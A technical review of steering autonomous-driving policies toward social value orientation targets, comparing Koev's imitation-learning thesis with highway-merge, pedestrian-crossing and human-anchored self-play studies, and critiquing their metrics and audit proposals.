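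The same arithmetic weakens another of Koev's arguments. The steered prosocial policy has a slightly lower collision rate than the prosocial expert (23% against 25%), which Koev treats as direct evidence that the method takes driving skill from all the demonstrations, including the cautious altruistic ones, and adds only the social character of the chosen target. But the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the steered policy's results. The steered policy also resolves fewer episodes than the expert, and a slightly larger share of its resolved episodes end in a crash.

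### What the target costs and what the learning costs

Koev tested the experts in the same traffic, so the figures separate the loss due to the social target itself from the further loss due to steering. The comparison starts with the egoistic expert because its reward has no social term.

| Target | Expert's arrivals | Target cost | Steered policy's arrivals | Learning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
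| 0° | 70% | none, by definition | 55% | 15 points |
| 45° | 54% | 16 points | 46% | 8 points |
| 90° | 0% | 70 points | 1% | none |

The steered prosocial policy arrives 24 points less often than the egoistic expert, and the social target accounts for two thirds of that loss. Comparing only the steered policies understates the target's effect. Their arrivals fall by nine points between 0° and 45°, because the egoistic policy loses more to imperfect learning than the prosocial one does.

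Koev attributes the egoistic policy's shortfall to the mixed demonstrations, two thirds of which show more cooperative driving, and to IQ-Learn's penalty on large rewards. The steered car is stopped for 21% of the time, against 2% for the expert. This loss of progress seems to have benefited other drivers. The egoistic expert's social total averages −2.00 per trip, while the steered policy's realised angle of 0° means its social total is close to zero. Some of the shortfall therefore reflects more considerate driving than the target required, and not simply worse driving.

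At 90°, the target itself causes the failure. The expert trained on that target for five million steps and never arrived, so imitating the expert more closely could not have helped. As in the gridworld, the bonus for arriving has no weight at this angle, while the vehicle keeps earning credit for waiting near the crossing.

The altruistic expert's collisions are harder to explain. A car averaging 5.8 km/h covers about 32 metres in 20 seconds, which takes it well into the area where the social reward applies. Other cars may hit it after it stops there, but Koev does not record where collisions happen or who causes them. The steered policy arrives about as rarely but crashes in 11% of episodes instead of 29%, so a policy can evidently avoid most of these crashes without arriving less often. It is unclear whether such a policy would also collect as much social reward as the expert, because Koev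 gives the steered policies' angles without the totals behind them.

Compared with the unsteered policy, which arrives in only 23.6% of episodes, steering towards 0° raises arrivals by about 31 percentage points and collisions by 11, while steering towards the prosocial target of 45° raises them by about 22 and 5. Only the altruistic target lowers both. A designer who starts from mixed demonstrations would therefore nearly double the car's arrivals by choosing the prosocial target. Among resolved episodes, the prosocial policy also crashes less often than the unsteered one (33% against 43%). The prosocial target reduces arrivals only relative to a policy trained or steered to drive selfishly.

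### How well the experts drive

These estimates of what was lost depend on the experts, and an expert that crashes in more than a quarter of its trips is an uncertain standard. The car's own reward partly explains the crashes. A car that stands still for a whole episode loses 0.15 at each of 20 steps and 0.5 for the timeout, a total of 3.5 before discounting. A car that collides loses 2, and the episode ends. An egoistic car therefore scores better by crashing at once than by never moving, even before any credit for progress and speed. The simulator's default reward has no penalty for standing still and a penalty of 5 for a collision.

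The weights also change what the target angle controls. Koev reuses the social weights from the gridworld, where the social reward includes a penalty of 5 for colliding with a neighbour. If this penalty applies whenever the ego vehicle hits another car, the total collision penalty is 2 at 0° and 0.71 × (2 + 5), or about 5, at 45°. Raising the angle from 0° to 45° would then more than double the collision penalty as well as make the car give more weight to other drivers' delays, and the effects of these two changes cannot be separated in the results. An egoistic expert with a collision penalty of 5 in its own reward would be a better comparison, and it might well crash less often than the present one without being any more considerate.

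Koev's experts collided in 25% to 29% of episodes, in the middle of the range that *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports for planners on the same simulator, although the protocols differ a good deal. *REINS* presents a planner that stores driving rules proposed by a language model after checking them in a predicted rollout, and compares it with eight others on several highway-env tasks with reactive traffic. At the intersection, the nine planners collided in 9% to 44% of episodes. Two classical methods, one that repeatedly optimises a short planned path and one that searches a tree of possible actions, collided in 25% and 24%.

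The episodes in that comparison also last 20 seconds, but the planners choose an action five times per second and the traffic is deliberately difficult. Cui and colleagues count an episode as a collision if any two of its 15 vehicles touch. They report no arrival rates in their main comparison, so a planner with few collisions may have gained some of its advantage by waiting, as the altruistic policy did.

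Zhu and colleagues report arrival rates for policies trained on corrections by human supervisors, who watched the car drive and took over when it made a mistake, sometimes too late. At the intersection, where the car had to turn left across traffic, five training methods produced arrival rates between 48% and 52%. Between 40% and 46% of episodes ended early because the car hit something, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The prosocial expert's 54% is close to these arrival rates, and the egoistic expert's 70% is well above them. However, Zhu and colleagues added vehicles and raised the speed limit, and their policies also had to steer, while the simulator steers Koev's car. The comparison suggests only that low arrival rates are common at this intersection even without a social target.

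Results from a simpler model of a junction suggest that the experts could improve. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses five vehicles and a limit of 20 seconds, with four decisions per second. Its reference policy, obtained by solving the problem directly, had no collisions in any of 4,500 states. The vehicles are points that all travel straight ahead and collide only when two come within half a metre of each other, so crossing is much easier than among full-sized cars. Still, a handful of vehicles and a 20-second limit do not by themselves make collisions unavoidable. If better experts at Koev's junction could cross safely after a short wait, the loss from the prosocial target might be far smaller than 16 points.

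### What the realised angle measures

Koev checks whether steering worked by computing the realised angle,

realised angle = atan2(mean social reward, mean own reward).

The function atan2 gives the angle of a point on a chart, with the policy's own reward on the horizontal axis and the social reward on the vertical axis. A policy that collects equal positive amounts of both has an angle of 45°.

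In the 7×7 grid, a stopped car collected about −5 in own reward and 3 in social reward, an angle of about 149°. Koev reports a similar angle, 152°, for the unsteered policy. The stopped car's angle exceeds 90° only because the own reward penalises it for failing to drive, so this measure cannot distinguish a car that is unable to cross the junction from an extremely altruistic one. The same thing happens at the simulated intersection, where the policy with 88% timeouts has a realised angle of 131°, which Koev calls "a bit off" the target of 90°.

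The result also depends on where the designer sets each reward's zero point. In the grid, the own reward subtracts 0.3 per step, or 7.5 over a full 25-step episode. Without that penalty, an own total of −5 would become 2.5, and the realised angle would drop from 149° to 50°. The car would look prosocial even though it would still be standing at the junction. Driving rewards have no agreed zero point, unlike the psychological test from which the angle comes, where all respondents choose among the same payoffs and the scorer subtracts 50 from both averages.

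Changing the scale of one reward also changes the angle. The steered prosocial policy has a realised angle of 30°. Doubling the weights in the social reward when computing the angle would raise it to 49° without changing how the car drives. The angle does not change when both rewards are multiplied by the same factor. A policy that averages 4 in each reward and one that averages 0.1 in each both have an angle of 45°, although the second earns almost no reward of either kind.

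Even a perfectly trained policy's realised angle can differ from its target angle. The target angle sets the direction in which training pushes, while the realised angle is the direction of the point where the policy ends up. In the invented junction of the first section, waiting for a gap is the best choice at every target between 37° and 72°, but its realised angle is always 63° because its payoffs are 1 for the car and 2 for others. Going first is best at a target of 0°, but its realised angle is −27°. The two angles would always agree only if the best achievable outcomes formed a circle around zero.

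Koev's experts show the same discrepancy. The thesis gives their average totals per trip, from which their realised angles follow by the same formula.

| Policy | Mean own total | Mean social total | Realised angle | Arrivals (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 0° | 7.13 | −2.00 | −16° | 70 | 29 |
| Steered, 0° | not reported | not reported | 0° | 55 | 29 |
| Expert, 45° | 4.88 | 0.68 | 8° | 54 | 25 |
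| Steered, 45° | not reported | not reported | 30° | 46 | 23 |
| Expert, 90° | 0.01 | 1.76 | 90° | 0 | 29 |
| Steered, 90° | not reported | not reported | 131° | 1 | 11 |

The expert trained directly for 45° has a realised angle of only 8°. The steered policy comes closer to 45° but does not necessarily optimise the 45° reward better. Its higher angle could come from being more considerate, making less progress, or both. Its arrival rate is lower, so reduced progress probably contributed.

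### Using the angle for audits

In the thesis abstract, Koev presents the target angle as part of a "concrete, auditable mechanism" for designers and regulators. Koev proposes that a manufacturer declare the target before a car goes into service, and that an auditor later compute the realised angle to check that the car behaves as declared. Koev argues that this fits two existing frameworks for managing AI systems, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. In Koev's account, both call for commitments that people can inspect in advance and behaviour that they can check against them.

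Declaring an angle makes someone responsible for the vehicle's social profile. This is an advantage over training on mixed recordings alone, where nobody chooses the profile or can be asked to justify it. Koev suggests that liability and insurance premiums could depend on the declared angle and that a city could require a minimum level of prosociality. Koev also acknowledges that a transparent choice may still be a bad one. For instance, a delivery company could lower the angle to save time while other road users bear the added risk.

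The check is much weaker than the declaration. Suppose an auditor accepted any policy within 20° of its declared target, the tolerance Koev used to judge the gridworld runs. The altruistic expert would pass, almost exactly on target, although it never arrives and crashes in 29% of episodes. The prosocial expert would fail by a wide margin, even though it was trained on exactly the reward its designer declared. The steered prosocial policy would pass, although it arrives less often than the prosocial expert. Requiring only a minimum angle of 45° would do no better, since it would accept both altruistic policies and reject both prosocial ones.

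An auditor would therefore need several competence figures alongside the angle. The shares of all episodes that end in arrival, collision and timeout would reveal a car that avoids collisions by not driving. The number of times the car entered the junction and its collisions per entry would show whether its crossings are safe. Typical crossing times would distinguish a car that waits for a gap from one that barely finishes within the limit. Koev recorded episode lengths but does not report them for the intersection. If a car is often hit while stationary, the auditor would also need to know who caused the collisions.

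The own and social totals should appear separately, because a policy can reach the same angle by gaining social reward or by losing own reward. The regulator would have to standardize the reward weights and the test traffic to make the totals comparable between manufacturers. Comparing a manufacturer's policy with two reference policies in the same traffic, one trained without a social term and one trained directly on the declared target, would then show how much competence was lost to the target and how much to the manufacturer's training method. A minimum arrival rate would exclude the altruistic policies here, regardless of their angles.

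### Limits of the experiment

Koev considers the use of synthetic experts the biggest limitation. Human drivers' rewards are unknown, so with recordings of their driving, nobody could train an expert on those rewards to measure the learning cost. The method also needs the vehicle's own reward and a social reward for every recorded step. So far Koev has computed these only from a simulator's complete state, with weights and an influence zone chosen by hand for each environment. An audit on real roads would face the same difficulty.

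Having only three target speeds may exaggerate the trade-off. A human driver can ease off slightly to let someone through or creep forward to look for a gap. Koev's car can only aim for a standstill, half speed or full speed, and must keep to its choice for a second, so it can lose a lot of progress to a small courtesy. IQ-Learn can handle continuous control, but Koev has not tested the steering method with it.

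The experiments also leave out deliberately harmful driving. The thesis's introduction gives such driving as one of two reasons for steering, because a minority of hostile demonstrations could raise a policy's collision rate. Koev planned to test steering on contaminated data but ran out of time. The egoistic expert is not a substitute for this test, because it disrupts others only as a side effect of making progress. It is still unknown whether the social term would protect against drivers who set out to obstruct or endanger others.

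Finally, the social reward counts only vehicles in cross traffic. It omits pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users and drivers queued behind the ego vehicle. Koev points out that an altruistic car that withdraws from the junction may help other cars while obstructing a pedestrian who wants to cross. An egoistic car might also assert itself more readily against a cyclist than against another car. Including these people would require measuring the harm to each group separately and deciding how much weight to give each. A single angle could not express those weights, and a car with the same angle might then yield to different people and have a different arrival rate.

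## Weighting other road users in the reward: highway merges and pedestrian crossings

At Koev's simulated intersection, raising the target angle made the car arrive less often. In earlier experiments on highway merging, the effect was the opposite over part of the range. Cars that gave some weight to other drivers led to more completed merges and fewer crashes than cars that gave none. In these experiments, the angle was part of the reward, and the cars learned by trial and error, without demonstrations. Success was also measured differently, since the vehicle that had to complete its manoeuvre was usually not one of the cars that gave weight to others.

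The merging experiments date from 2021 to 2024. Liu and colleagues used the same weighting in 2025 to balance a car's energy use against traffic flow, and in 2026 Koev moved it from the reward into the loss for learning from demonstrations.

### A merge that needs help

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) simulated a highway with an on-ramp, four automated cars and 20 human-driven ones. One vehicle, either human-driven or automated, comes down the ramp at about 24 metres per second and must merge before the ramp ends. The simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, with a desired gap of only one metre plus the distance travelled in half a second, or 13.5 metres at their desired speed of 25 metres per second. They give some weight to others when they change lanes, but they do not slow down to let the merging vehicle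 in.

No vehicle can stop on the highway or the ramp. If the merging vehicle finds no gap, it hits a barrier at the end of the ramp, and the episode counts as both a failed merge and a crash. Toghi and colleagues chose this rule to exclude unrealistic solutions that involve stopping on a highway. The rule also prevents the car from waiting until time runs out, the outcome that dominated Koev's results at 90°.

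The reward uses the familiar cosine and sine, with a second angle, θ, that divides the social part between two groups:

total reward = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × [sin θ × automated cars' reward + cos θ × human drivers' reward].

A car's own reward depends on its speed and the distance it covers, minus a penalty for changes in acceleration. The part of the reward for human drivers gives nearby drivers more weight than distant ones. A successful merge adds a bonus only to the social part, so at an angle of 0° a car on the highway gains nothing directly from letting another vehicle in. The 2021 preprint calls this bonus the dominating signal in training, while the journal version of the same title (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2022) says only that its effect is significant.

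Training four cars at once is difficult because each car's surroundings change as the other three learn. Toghi and colleagues therefore train one car while holding the others fixed, copy its updated network to all four, and repeat with the next car. The trained cars all use the same policy and share their observations by radio but not their planned actions, so any coordination has to come from the reward.

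### What the angle changed

To find the best angle, Toghi and colleagues trained a large set of policies between 0° and 90° and scored each by averaging the percentage of episodes with a crash and the percentage with a failed merge. The best angle fell between the purely egoistic and purely altruistic extremes. They used it in the comparisons below, testing each policy on 2,000 new episodes.

| Cars with a social weight | Whose reward they count | Merging vehicle | Failed merges | Crashes | Average distance |
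|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only their own | Human-driven | Most episodes | – | – |
| None | Only their own | Automated | Over a third | – | – |
| All four | Automated cars | Human-driven | Most episodes | – | – |
| One | Automated cars and human drivers | Human-driven | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | Automated cars and human drivers | Human-driven | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

The third and fifth rows have the same target angle but different values of θ. In the third, θ is 90° and human drivers have no weight, so the four cars are considerate towards each other, but most human-driven vehicles still fail to merge. In the fifth, θ is 45° and almost nine merges in ten succeed. A car's target angle alone is therefore not enough to predict how it will treat a particular road user.

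The fourth row suggests that a single considerate car achieves little. With 2,000 episodes per policy, chance variation in the traffic is about one percentage point, far less than the 62-point difference between one social car and four. But Toghi and colleagues designed the task so that no car could open a gap alone, and they left out starting positions from which the merge would always succeed or always fail. The result shows how much cooperation can matter when a merge depends on it, but it is little evidence of how often real merges depend on it.

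The score used to choose the angle covers less than it appears to. A failed merge counts as a crash in this simulator, so the failed-merge and crash percentages are almost identical in the last two rows of the table. The score also does not include distance travelled, so an angle that produced slightly more failed merges but much faster traffic would not have been chosen.

Some of the failures also came from limits on what the policy could learn from its inputs, not from the angle. In a separate test, Toghi and colleagues added the merging vehicle to what the automated cars could observe, and failed merges fell from 4.2% to 1.7% without any change to the social target.

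### Who pays for the gap

In an example that Toghi and colleagues trace in detail, an automated car they call the guide slows down, holding back the traffic behind it, and then moves to the left lane so that the merging vehicle can take its place. When a human-driven car blocks its new lane, the guide moves back to the right and follows the other automated cars. Those cars have meanwhile sped up to make room, which uses more energy and lowers their own reward.

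Toghi and colleagues found that both human-driven and automated cars travelled further on average when the automated cars were social than when they were egoistic. The guide does delay a whole line of drivers for the sake of one, but the delay fades as it spreads backwards, because drivers further back have room to absorb it.

The average only partly answers the objection, because it can rise for the automated cars as a group while the guide does worse. It also combines two benefits, smoother traffic and fewer crashes, and a fleet that crashes in most episodes is a weak baseline. The comparison supports the claim that the group gains from cooperation in this task, but a driver directly behind the guide may still be worse off.

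This invented example shows why an intermediate angle can be best. Suppose that slowing down delays the guide by 2 seconds and each of three drivers behind it by 1 second, but saves the merging driver 10 seconds. The other drivers save 7 seconds in total, so the group as a whole saves 5. Under the cosine and sine formula, the guide slows down if 7 sin(angle) is greater than 2 cos(angle), which is true for any angle above about 16°.

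Now suppose nine drivers are behind the guide. The others gain only 1 second in total, and the group as a whole loses 1 second. The guide slows down only at angles above about 63°.

| Guide's angle | Three drivers behind (group gains 5 s) | Nine drivers behind (group loses 1 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | Keeps its speed | Keeps its speed |
| 45° | Slows down | Keeps its speed |
| 80° | Slows down | Slows down |

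The egoistic guide fails to slow down in a case where this would save the group time, while the strongly altruistic guide slows down in a case where this would delay the group overall. At 45°, the guide weights its own reward and the social reward equally, so it slows down exactly when this saves time overall. This holds only if the social reward includes everyone affected and measures their gains in the same units as the guide's own. Toghi and colleagues give less weight to distant drivers and judge policies by crashes and merges instead of total reward, so the best angle in their simulator may not be 45°.

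The same example shows why a purely altruistic fleet need not stop. At 90°, a car gives no weight to its own speed, but its reward still counts the delay it causes the drivers behind it. Koev's social reward leaves those drivers out, so it does not discourage standing still.

### When other drivers are aggressive

How much a social weight helps depends on whether another driver would have made room anyway. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) varied how aggressively simulated human drivers behaved at a merge and a highway exit. The aggressive drivers stay half a second behind the car in front, accelerate at up to 7 metres per second squared and give no weight to others when changing lanes. The conservative drivers stay three seconds behind, accelerate at no more than 1 metre per second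 squared and give others' acceleration as much weight as their own.

Valiente and colleagues compared egoistic cars with social cars set to the best angle from the earlier work, without sweeping the angle themselves. They found that the social cars' advantage grew as the human drivers became more aggressive. They also tested a single social car among egoistic ones.

| Human drivers | Crashes, four social cars | Crashes, one social car | Average distance, four social cars |
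|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.2% | 24.1% | 397 m |
| Moderate | 0.1% | 17.4% | 354 m |
| Conservative | 0% | 2.3% | 281 m |

Conservative drivers usually let the merging vehicle in on their own, so the automated cars have little to improve, and the guide simply accelerates. Among moderate drivers, it slows briefly and then quickly regains speed. Among aggressive drivers, it slows down and holds back the line behind it. The same target angle therefore makes the guide give up considerable speed among aggressive drivers but none among conservative ones.

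The traffic in which a car is trained matters for the same reason. Cars trained among conservative drivers did badly among aggressive ones, probably because they had learned to rely on others to make room. Cars trained among moderate or mixed drivers adapted better.

The social weight is only one reason for the very low crash rates. Valiente and colleagues also added a safety filter, which predicts several steps ahead and removes any action that would bring the car too close to a collision. The policy then chooses the best remaining action rather than the safest, since always choosing the safest could make the car so cautious that it holds up traffic. Their cars also use a network that processes the last ten observations together.

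Valiente and colleagues retrained earlier designs in the same traffic for comparison with their new one. Among aggressive drivers, a 2021 design by Toghi and colleagues crashed in 21.3% of episodes, a second 2021 design by the same group, closer to the new one, crashed in 3.1%, and the new design crashed in 0.2%. Both earlier designs aimed for socially considerate driving, so most of the improvement came from better learning and the filter. A designer who saw only the 21.3% figure could easily have blamed the social target for the crashes.

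The distances in the table are a poor way to compare competence across rows. Cars crashed less often among conservative drivers than among aggressive ones, but covered 116 metres less. Conservative drivers accelerate slowly and leave long gaps, which limits everyone's progress regardless of the policy.

### When the merging car carries the social weight

In the experiments so far, the cars with a social weight in their reward were mostly those already on the highway. *RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) gave that weight to the merging car instead. The car enters a 75-metre ramp at 13 metres per second and then has a 200-metre lane alongside the highway to merge. Its policy chooses one of 13 acceleration levels or a lane change.

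The highway traffic averages 26 metres per second, and about 1,080 cars per hour use the lane the merging car has to join. A car therefore passes every 3.3 seconds on average, with roughly 87 metres between one car and the next. At its maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the merging car needs about 85 metres to match their speed. In this traffic, a competent car should often be able to merge without anyone making a sacrifice.

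Poots's social reward covers the two drivers most affected, directly ahead of and behind the merging car in the adjacent lane. The speed-related parts of the two rewards are

own: w₁ × own speed + w₂ × min(speed of car ahead − own speed, 0)

others': w₅ × min(own speed − speed of car behind, 0).

Each w is a weight, and min takes the smaller of two numbers. The car's own reward rises with speed but penalizes going faster than the car ahead. The others' reward has two terms for the gap and a penalty for going slower than the car behind, whose driver would have to brake.

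If both neighbours travel at 26 metres per second, a car merging at the same speed incurs neither penalty. A car merging at 13 incurs a social penalty of 13w₅. The social penalty therefore encourages the car to speed up, even at 90°, where the car's own speed has no weight. The speed terms in this reward create very little conflict between social alignment and driving competence, whereas those in Koev's reward create a great deal because slowing down earns social credit.

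Poots trained policies at a range of angles and recommends 45°, where both parts of the reward count equally. Poots reports that the resulting car matches or improves on the collision rates of earlier merging models and also avoids near misses. The earlier rates that Poots cites range from 4.2% in recorded highway traffic to zero in simulation. The models drove in different traffic, so the comparison is rough.

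Uncooperative drivers were also rarer in testing than in training, making up a quarter of the human drivers in the right-hand lane instead of half. Valiente and colleagues found that other drivers' behaviour strongly affects crash rates, so a car trained by Poots's method might do less well where few drivers make room.

### Pedestrians and who counts

A car that gives way on a highway usually trades one driver's time for another's. At a pedestrian crossing, the pedestrian risks injury, while the person in the car mostly risks a delay. In the early 2020s, Crosato and colleagues applied SVO to crossings using reinforcement learning, intending the social term to keep the car from freezing. According to Poots, they varied the SVO angle to change how the car treated pedestrians.

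When pedestrians are present, the designer has to decide whether the social reward should also include the drivers waiting behind the car. Suppose that stopping at a crossing delays the car by 5 seconds, saves one pedestrian 8 seconds and delays each driver behind by 4 seconds. The car stops when the others' gain times sin(angle) is greater than 5 cos(angle).

| Who the social reward counts | Others' gain if the car stops | Car stops at angles |
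|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian | 8 s | Above 32° |
| The pedestrian and one driver behind | 4 s | Above 51° |
| The pedestrian and two drivers behind | 0 s | None below 90° |
| One driver behind, but not the pedestrian | −4 s | None |

A car set to 45° stops in the first case and drives on in the other three, although its designer would call it prosocial in all four. In the last case, raising the angle strengthens the car's preference for driving on. Toghi and colleagues found a similar effect with human drivers, who mostly failed to merge when the automated cars gave weight only to one another in their rewards.

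Adding up seconds may also be the wrong way to weigh these interests. Most people would probably not accept that a long enough queue of cars entitles a driver to cut off a pedestrian, and traffic law often gives the pedestrian priority regardless of the queue. A designer could account for this by giving pedestrians a larger weight or by making priority at crossings a fixed rule. Either choice affects the car's behaviour independently of the angle.

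Robots that move among pedestrians face a similar problem. A 2026 study of robot navigation used a reward based on proxemics, the study of how much distance people keep from one another, with a weight λ on the social term. Changing λ traded completed trips against the distance the robot kept from people. The completion rate in such a test covers only the robot's own trips, so it would not show whether people reached their destinations sooner because the robot kept out of their way.

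### One car's trip or everyone's

Whether a social weight appears to reduce driving competence depends partly on whose driving the experimenter scores. Koev counts how often the car with the social weight arrives. Toghi and colleagues measure how often a vehicle that others help manages to merge, how often any vehicle crashes, and the average distance all vehicles travel. The guide vehicle in their simulator looks better than an egoistic car because the score includes the vehicle it lets in. It would look worse if it were scored on how steadily it kept its own speed.

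| Experiment | Who carries the social weight | Whose competence the main figures describe |
|---|---|---|
| Koev | The car crossing the junction | That car |
| Toghi and colleagues | Cars on the highway | The merging vehicle and the traffic as a whole |
| Valiente and colleagues | Cars on the highway | The merging or exiting vehicle and the traffic as a whole |
| Poots | The merging car | The merging car and its neighbours |

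A more altruistic policy can still score worse when the whole group is scored. At Koev's intersection, the altruistic expert's own total was 4.87 lower than the prosocial expert's, while the other drivers' total, in the version that counts what they receive, was only 0.08 higher. A plain sum of the two would still favour the prosocial expert by a wide margin. Group scoring might show an improvement from egoistic to prosocial, because other drivers clearly benefited, although the car itself arrived less often.

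Adding a social term to the reward can even help the cars trained with it. A 2025 experiment simulated 111 travellers on the road network of Saint-Arnoult, ten of them in automated cars that learned which route to take. Adding the term shortened the automated cars' own trips as well. One possible reason is that when several selfish cars learn at once, they tend to crowd onto the same promising route and delay each other. A penalty for delaying others discourages this.

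The cars in this experiment only chose routes. They did not have to judge gaps, yield or avoid collisions, so the experiment provides no evidence that a social term makes a car better at handling a junction. It does show that a car's own result can improve when the other cars adopt the same target, which a test with a single social car would not reveal.

A manufacturer might also make the opposite mistake and cite a fleet-wide improvement as evidence that its cars with the social weight drive well, even though their passengers arrive later than they otherwise would. An experimenter can rule this out by reporting arrivals, crashes and travel times separately for those cars, the road users they are meant to help, and everyone else nearby. Testing one such car as well as a full fleet would then show whether the first buyers benefit or are worse off until enough other people have bought one.

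## Human-like driving as the target: self-play held close to human data

The first cars to use a new policy will drive mostly among people. This is a problem for self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a policy trains against copies of itself, because the copies may settle on ways of driving that people do not share. Several groups have tried to solve this by training the policy to reach its destination while staying close to what human drivers do, instead of including other drivers' rewards in its objective.

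### How copies can agree on something strange

At the start of self-play, all copies of the policy drive almost at random. They improve together, so the policy always practises against drivers of about its own level. Self-play needs no recordings of people, and simulated practice takes little compute. Current simulators produce between 300,000 and 20 million steps per second on a single consumer graphics card, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026).

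In chess or Go, a policy that learns by playing itself also plays well against strangers. Driving is different because drivers have to agree on conventions, and many conventions work equally well as long as everyone follows the same one. For example, a policy trained by self-play could learn to let the car that reaches a junction second go first. Two copies of this policy would never collide there and neither would wait long, so a test against copies would give it a perfect result. Among people who go in order of arrival, the same policy would pull out in front of anyone who got there before it. If it arrived first, it would wait for a driver who was also waiting.

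Designers can discourage such behaviour by adding terms to the reward. GIGAFLOW, a large self-play project from 2025, produced natural-looking driving this way, but Cornelisse and colleagues point out that it took nine individually tuned reward terms. They wanted to know how much of this work a small amount of human data could replace.

### The KL penalty

Cornelisse and colleagues train in two steps. First they fit a policy, the anchor, to recordings of human driving by raising the probability it gives to each action the driver took. Then they freeze the anchor and train a second policy from scratch in self-play, with the loss

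loss = PPO loss + λ × average KL(anchor ‖ policy).

PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can shift the policy. The second term is the KL penalty. In a single situation it equals

KL(anchor ‖ policy) = Σ p(a) × log [p(a) / q(a)],

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the anchor and the policy give to action a, and the sum runs over all actions. The average covers the situations that the policy drives itself into, including many that never occurred in the recordings.

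Some groups swap the two policies in the formula, and their order matters for a car at a junction. In this invented example, the anchor stops 60% of the time.

| Policy | Stops | Drives slowly | Drives fast | KL(anchor ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ anchor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the anchor | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly brisker | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Pushy | 5% | 5% | 90% | 1.81 | 1.76 |
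| Always stops | 100% | 0% | 0% | Infinite | 0.51 |

Both versions penalise the pushy car heavily. The first also rules out a car that always stops, because it penalises a policy for never doing something the anchor sometimes does. The second mainly penalises actions the anchor rarely takes. The anchor often stops here, so the penalty for always stopping is fairly small.

The weight λ, which Cornelisse and colleagues set at 0.075, controls the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the method is ordinary self-play. Raising λ leaves the reward for arriving unchanged, whereas raising Koev's target angle reduces that reward, which reaches zero at 90°. A very large λ would still make the penalty outweigh the reward, and the policy would then copy the anchor, including its mistakes.

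Similar penalties had already helped programs cooperate with people in the board game Diplomacy. Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied the idea to driving in 2024 as human-regularised PPO. Their simulator ran at only 2,000 steps per second, and training on 140 million steps from 200 scenes took five days, which made it hard to test different amounts of human data.

### Half an hour of human driving

The 2026 experiment uses a much faster simulator, PufferDrive, and trains each policy for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings. Each scene contains up to 32 road users, each of which has to reach its last recorded position. The reward is 1 for getting within two metres of that position and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

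Cornelisse and colleagues trained anchors on 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 scenes, or roughly 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. They then tested the finished policies on 10,000 new scenes, once with copies of the policy driving every vehicle and once with the policy driving one car among vehicles replayed from recordings. A trip succeeds if the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. The car is at fault in a collision if the other vehicle was in front of it and it was moving towards that vehicle.

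| Human data | Successful trips, replay | Collisions among copies | All collisions, replay | At-fault collisions, replay | Off the road, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

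With at least half an hour of data, the anchored policies succeed as often as the unanchored one and cause about a third as many collisions. Using sixty times as much data does not clearly reduce at-fault collisions further. The anchor trained on 10 minutes of data, however, lowers competence by 2.6 percentage points. That anchor was trained on only 67 scenes and imitates people poorly, which is a likelier cause of the drop than a conflict between human-like driving and reaching the destination.

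The policies also drive far better than their anchors. The 30-minute anchor alone succeeds in only 37% of replayed scenes. Imitation needs much more data to become competent. After training on the full 52 days of Waymo recordings, SMART, a leading imitation model, succeeded in 65% of trips and had at-fault collisions in 1.6%.

The anchored policies leave the road about twice as often as the unanchored one, which cancels more than half of the gain from fewer at-fault collisions at 30 minutes. Cornelisse and colleagues focus on the collisions, and the size of the off-road increase is uncertain given their margins of error.

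Anchoring the policy to human driving also makes trips longer, which the table does not show. The unanchored policy finishes a trip in 38 steps (3.8 seconds) on average, and the anchored one takes 64. This delay does not affect the success rate, but it lowers the discounted reward used in training. With a discount of 0.99 per step, reaching the goal after 38 steps is worth 0.68 at the start of the trip, while reaching it after 64 steps is worth 0.53, about a fifth less. Few passengers would want the faster car, though, because it accelerates hard and swerves around other vehicles.

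Anchored and unanchored policies learn to reach their goals about equally well, but the unanchored policy's action probabilities drift further from the anchor's throughout training, while the anchored policy's stay close. This is expected, because the penalty is designed to keep them close. Comparison with the recorded drivers gives more independent evidence. The anchor reduced the average error along the direction of travel from 13.3 to 5.6 metres and the sideways error from 2.4 to 1.3 metres, so most of the improvement comes from driving at a more human pace.

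The remaining collisions were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much each at-fault impact changed the car's velocity, a common indicator of injury risk. The change exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of impacts without an anchor and 2.0% with one. The reported mean change fell only from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second, but the exact size of the improvement is unclear because the 2.10 figure is too low to fit the reported shares, which imply a mean of at least 2.4.

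### What copies and recordings can each reveal

A policy that has learned conventions only its copies share should cause more collisions among recorded human drivers than among copies. Cornelisse and colleagues call this difference in at-fault collision rates the self-play-to-replay gap, and also label it "zero-shot coordination", a term from research on cooperation between strangers. With 50,000 training scenes, the gap is about 1.5 percentage points for unanchored policies and 0.2 for anchored ones.

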